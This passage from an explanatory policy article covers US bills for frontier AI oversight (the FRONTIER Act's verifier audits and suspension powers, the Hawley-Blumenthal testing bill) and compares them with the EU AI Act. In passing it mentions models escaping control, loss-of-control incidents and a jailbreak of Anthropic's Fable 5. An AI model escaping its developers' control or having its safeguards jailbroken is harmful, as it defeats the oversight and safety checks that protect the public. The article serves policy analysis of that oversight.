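| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarize the risks of internal use for Commerce, normally every three months |
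| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess it continuously |

The bill is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a cyberattack or other serious crime that the model carries out largely on its own, or a model that escapes control. This definition is broader than the June order's cyber threshold.

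For a very large developer, an assessment would work like this:

1. The verifier examines the company's records, staff and systems, and reports to Commerce and the company at the same time. It must do so at least every six months.
2. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the company sends Commerce its response and publishes an edited version of the verifier's report.

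None of these steps has to happen before a launch. A developer could publish its own report and release the model on the same day, so the bill would add almost no delay but would give defenders no time to prepare before the release. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have up to 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary.

#### The power to suspend a model

The commerce secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it by making a new finding.

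A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to justify a renewal. Courts could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June, and a shutdown of that length could begin and end without a judge considering it.

Still, Anthropic would have been much better off under this process. It would have received a written order describing the danger and the conditions for ending the suspension, and a hearing at which Commerce had to present its evidence. The narrow jailbreak that Amazon reported would probably not have met the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

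The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit informal pressure, but officials could try to get around the clause by giving a different reason. Lutnick's June letter relied on other grounds, and a future secretary might argue that the clause doesn't cover them.

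#### Objections to the bill

NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing that could expose trade secrets, according to ArcaMax. The July bill would partly address the second objection by letting developers impose security rules on verifiers and remove trade secrets from published reports, and by exempting the unedited reports from Freedom of Information Act requests. Those protections would also make it easier for a company to hide embarrassing findings, so the bill lets the Commerce Department review any edits officials consider excessive.

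People who worry about weak oversight have other reasons to object. States could no longer enforce their own rules on how developers test for catastrophic risks, report those risks or submit to audits. The sponsors reply that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Verifiers would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster. This immunity may be necessary to persuade firms to do the work, but it removes one reason to be careful. The Commerce Department could still revoke verifiers' licenses, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether they remained independent of the AI industry.

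A less obvious weakness is that Commerce could raise the bill's computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let developers train a dangerous model with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

The bill's incident reporting would probably make the most immediate difference. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, points out that a developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was harmed. On that reading, the bill would have given developers 72 hours to tell Commerce about last summer's break-ins. Verification would take much longer to start. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules. If it took all 180 and licensed a verifier on the last day, existing very large developers would have until about a year and a half after enactment to hire one.

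### Compulsory tests and the power to block

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter system in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department try to break models' safeguards using methods at least as strong as those it expects from real attackers. The department would also arrange independent assessments where feasible and give developers formal reports on the risks. A developer that did not comply could not release a covered model, even as open source, and would owe at least $1 million a day if it released one anyway, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

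Even this bill mainly forces companies to take part in the testing. Blocking models that do badly would also require a standard for how dangerous a model can be. Officials would have to decide what to do about scores close to the limit, and whether a company could release a risky model with strong safeguards. If the law left all this to officials, they could have as much discretion as they have now under the secret framework.

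#### Who wants required testing

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. It would turn recent and pending state laws, including California's SB 53, into national rules that replace the state versions. It would also strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank. OpenAI wanted testing to be required but release decisions to stay with developers, so a poor test result could not block a release.

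After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic went further and accepted a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a transparent statute governed it. Anthropic had experienced such a power, but it also had an obvious interest in replacing the process that had just hurt it.

Support for strict rules extends to Trump's political base. In the week he called off the first signing, more than 60 people, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before companies could release them. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter. It had no visible effect on the order, which kept its clause against compulsory licensing.

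The May poll of Republican voters from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, is weaker evidence than its large majorities suggest. Kahn paraphrased the questions instead of quoting them. Oddly, more respondents supported a power to block models that pose a national security threat (87%) than supported testing (79%), probably because the blocking question assumed the model was already known to be dangerous, which is the hardest thing to establish in practice. Neither question, as paraphrased, mentioned delay or competition with China. The poll is good evidence that Republican voters don't object to regulation on principle, but it doesn't show how much delay they would accept.

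#### Delay and the review clock

The main objection to compulsory testing is that it could delay every American release. The delays could be longer than under voluntary review if developers had to wait for an overworked agency. The Congressional Research Service also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, and a compulsory scheme would collect more of these details.

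Congress can require a test and still limit how long it takes. American merger law already works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information, which extends the wait. Officials who want to block the deal generally have to go to court. A similar rule for AI would add about a month to most releases, the same as a full review under the June order. Longer investigations would be the main danger to competitiveness, so a law would need a firm limit on those too.

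#### Do large developers want rules that hurt rivals?

Critics suspect that large developers support regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't. Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan they feared that safety frameworks would entrench "government-approved" closed models.

The size limits in the FRONTIER Act address much of this. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said it covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. A developer that trained a model above the compute threshold but had little revenue would mainly have to publish reports and disclose incidents. If an annual audit cost $1 million, three years of audits would cost the smallest "large" developer 0.3% of its AI spending and a very large developer at the $10 billion threshold 0.03%, so the burden would be minor even for the smaller company.

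The suspicion is more reasonable for compulsory testing of open-weight models. Their developers often earn little from each release and can't limit it to approved customers until testing is finished. But exempting these models would leave untested the releases that nobody can reverse. Congress could reduce the unfairness by paying for the tests and giving small developers priority.

### What Europe requires

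The EU's AI Act offers a working example of compulsory duties without approval before release. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It then has to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
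- assess and reduce the risks it finds;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its computers from attack.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can request documents and, if those are not enough, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

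The European fines are much larger than those in the American bills. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $3 billion. At the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum of $1 million a day, fines would take more than eight years to reach that amount. But the maximum for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, with possible prison terms for willful violations.

Critics of the European rules usually object that the duties are vague. The Commission tried to clarify them through a voluntary code of practice, which generally calls for outside evaluators and a report to the AI Office by the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. The other companies' signatures suggest that large developers can manage the duties, but they don't show that the tests are good.

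Europe is also a limited precedent, because the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026 and the EU has few frontier developers whose lead a delay could harm. But the rules do show that a government can have the power to recall a model without making every developer wait for permission to release one.

### The bills after the November elections

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to have their models tested before release. The FRONTIER Act, now numbered H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

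Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees that decide which bills advance. That should help Trahan, but Democrats may be less willing to override state laws, which is the part of the bill many companies want most. A new version without that provision could lose Republican votes and industry support.

Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing". If the six companies hire credible auditors by 31 December and publish useful results, he will have a better argument for leaving the matter to them. If they miss the dates or keep the findings private, supporters of a law can cite that when the new Congress meets.
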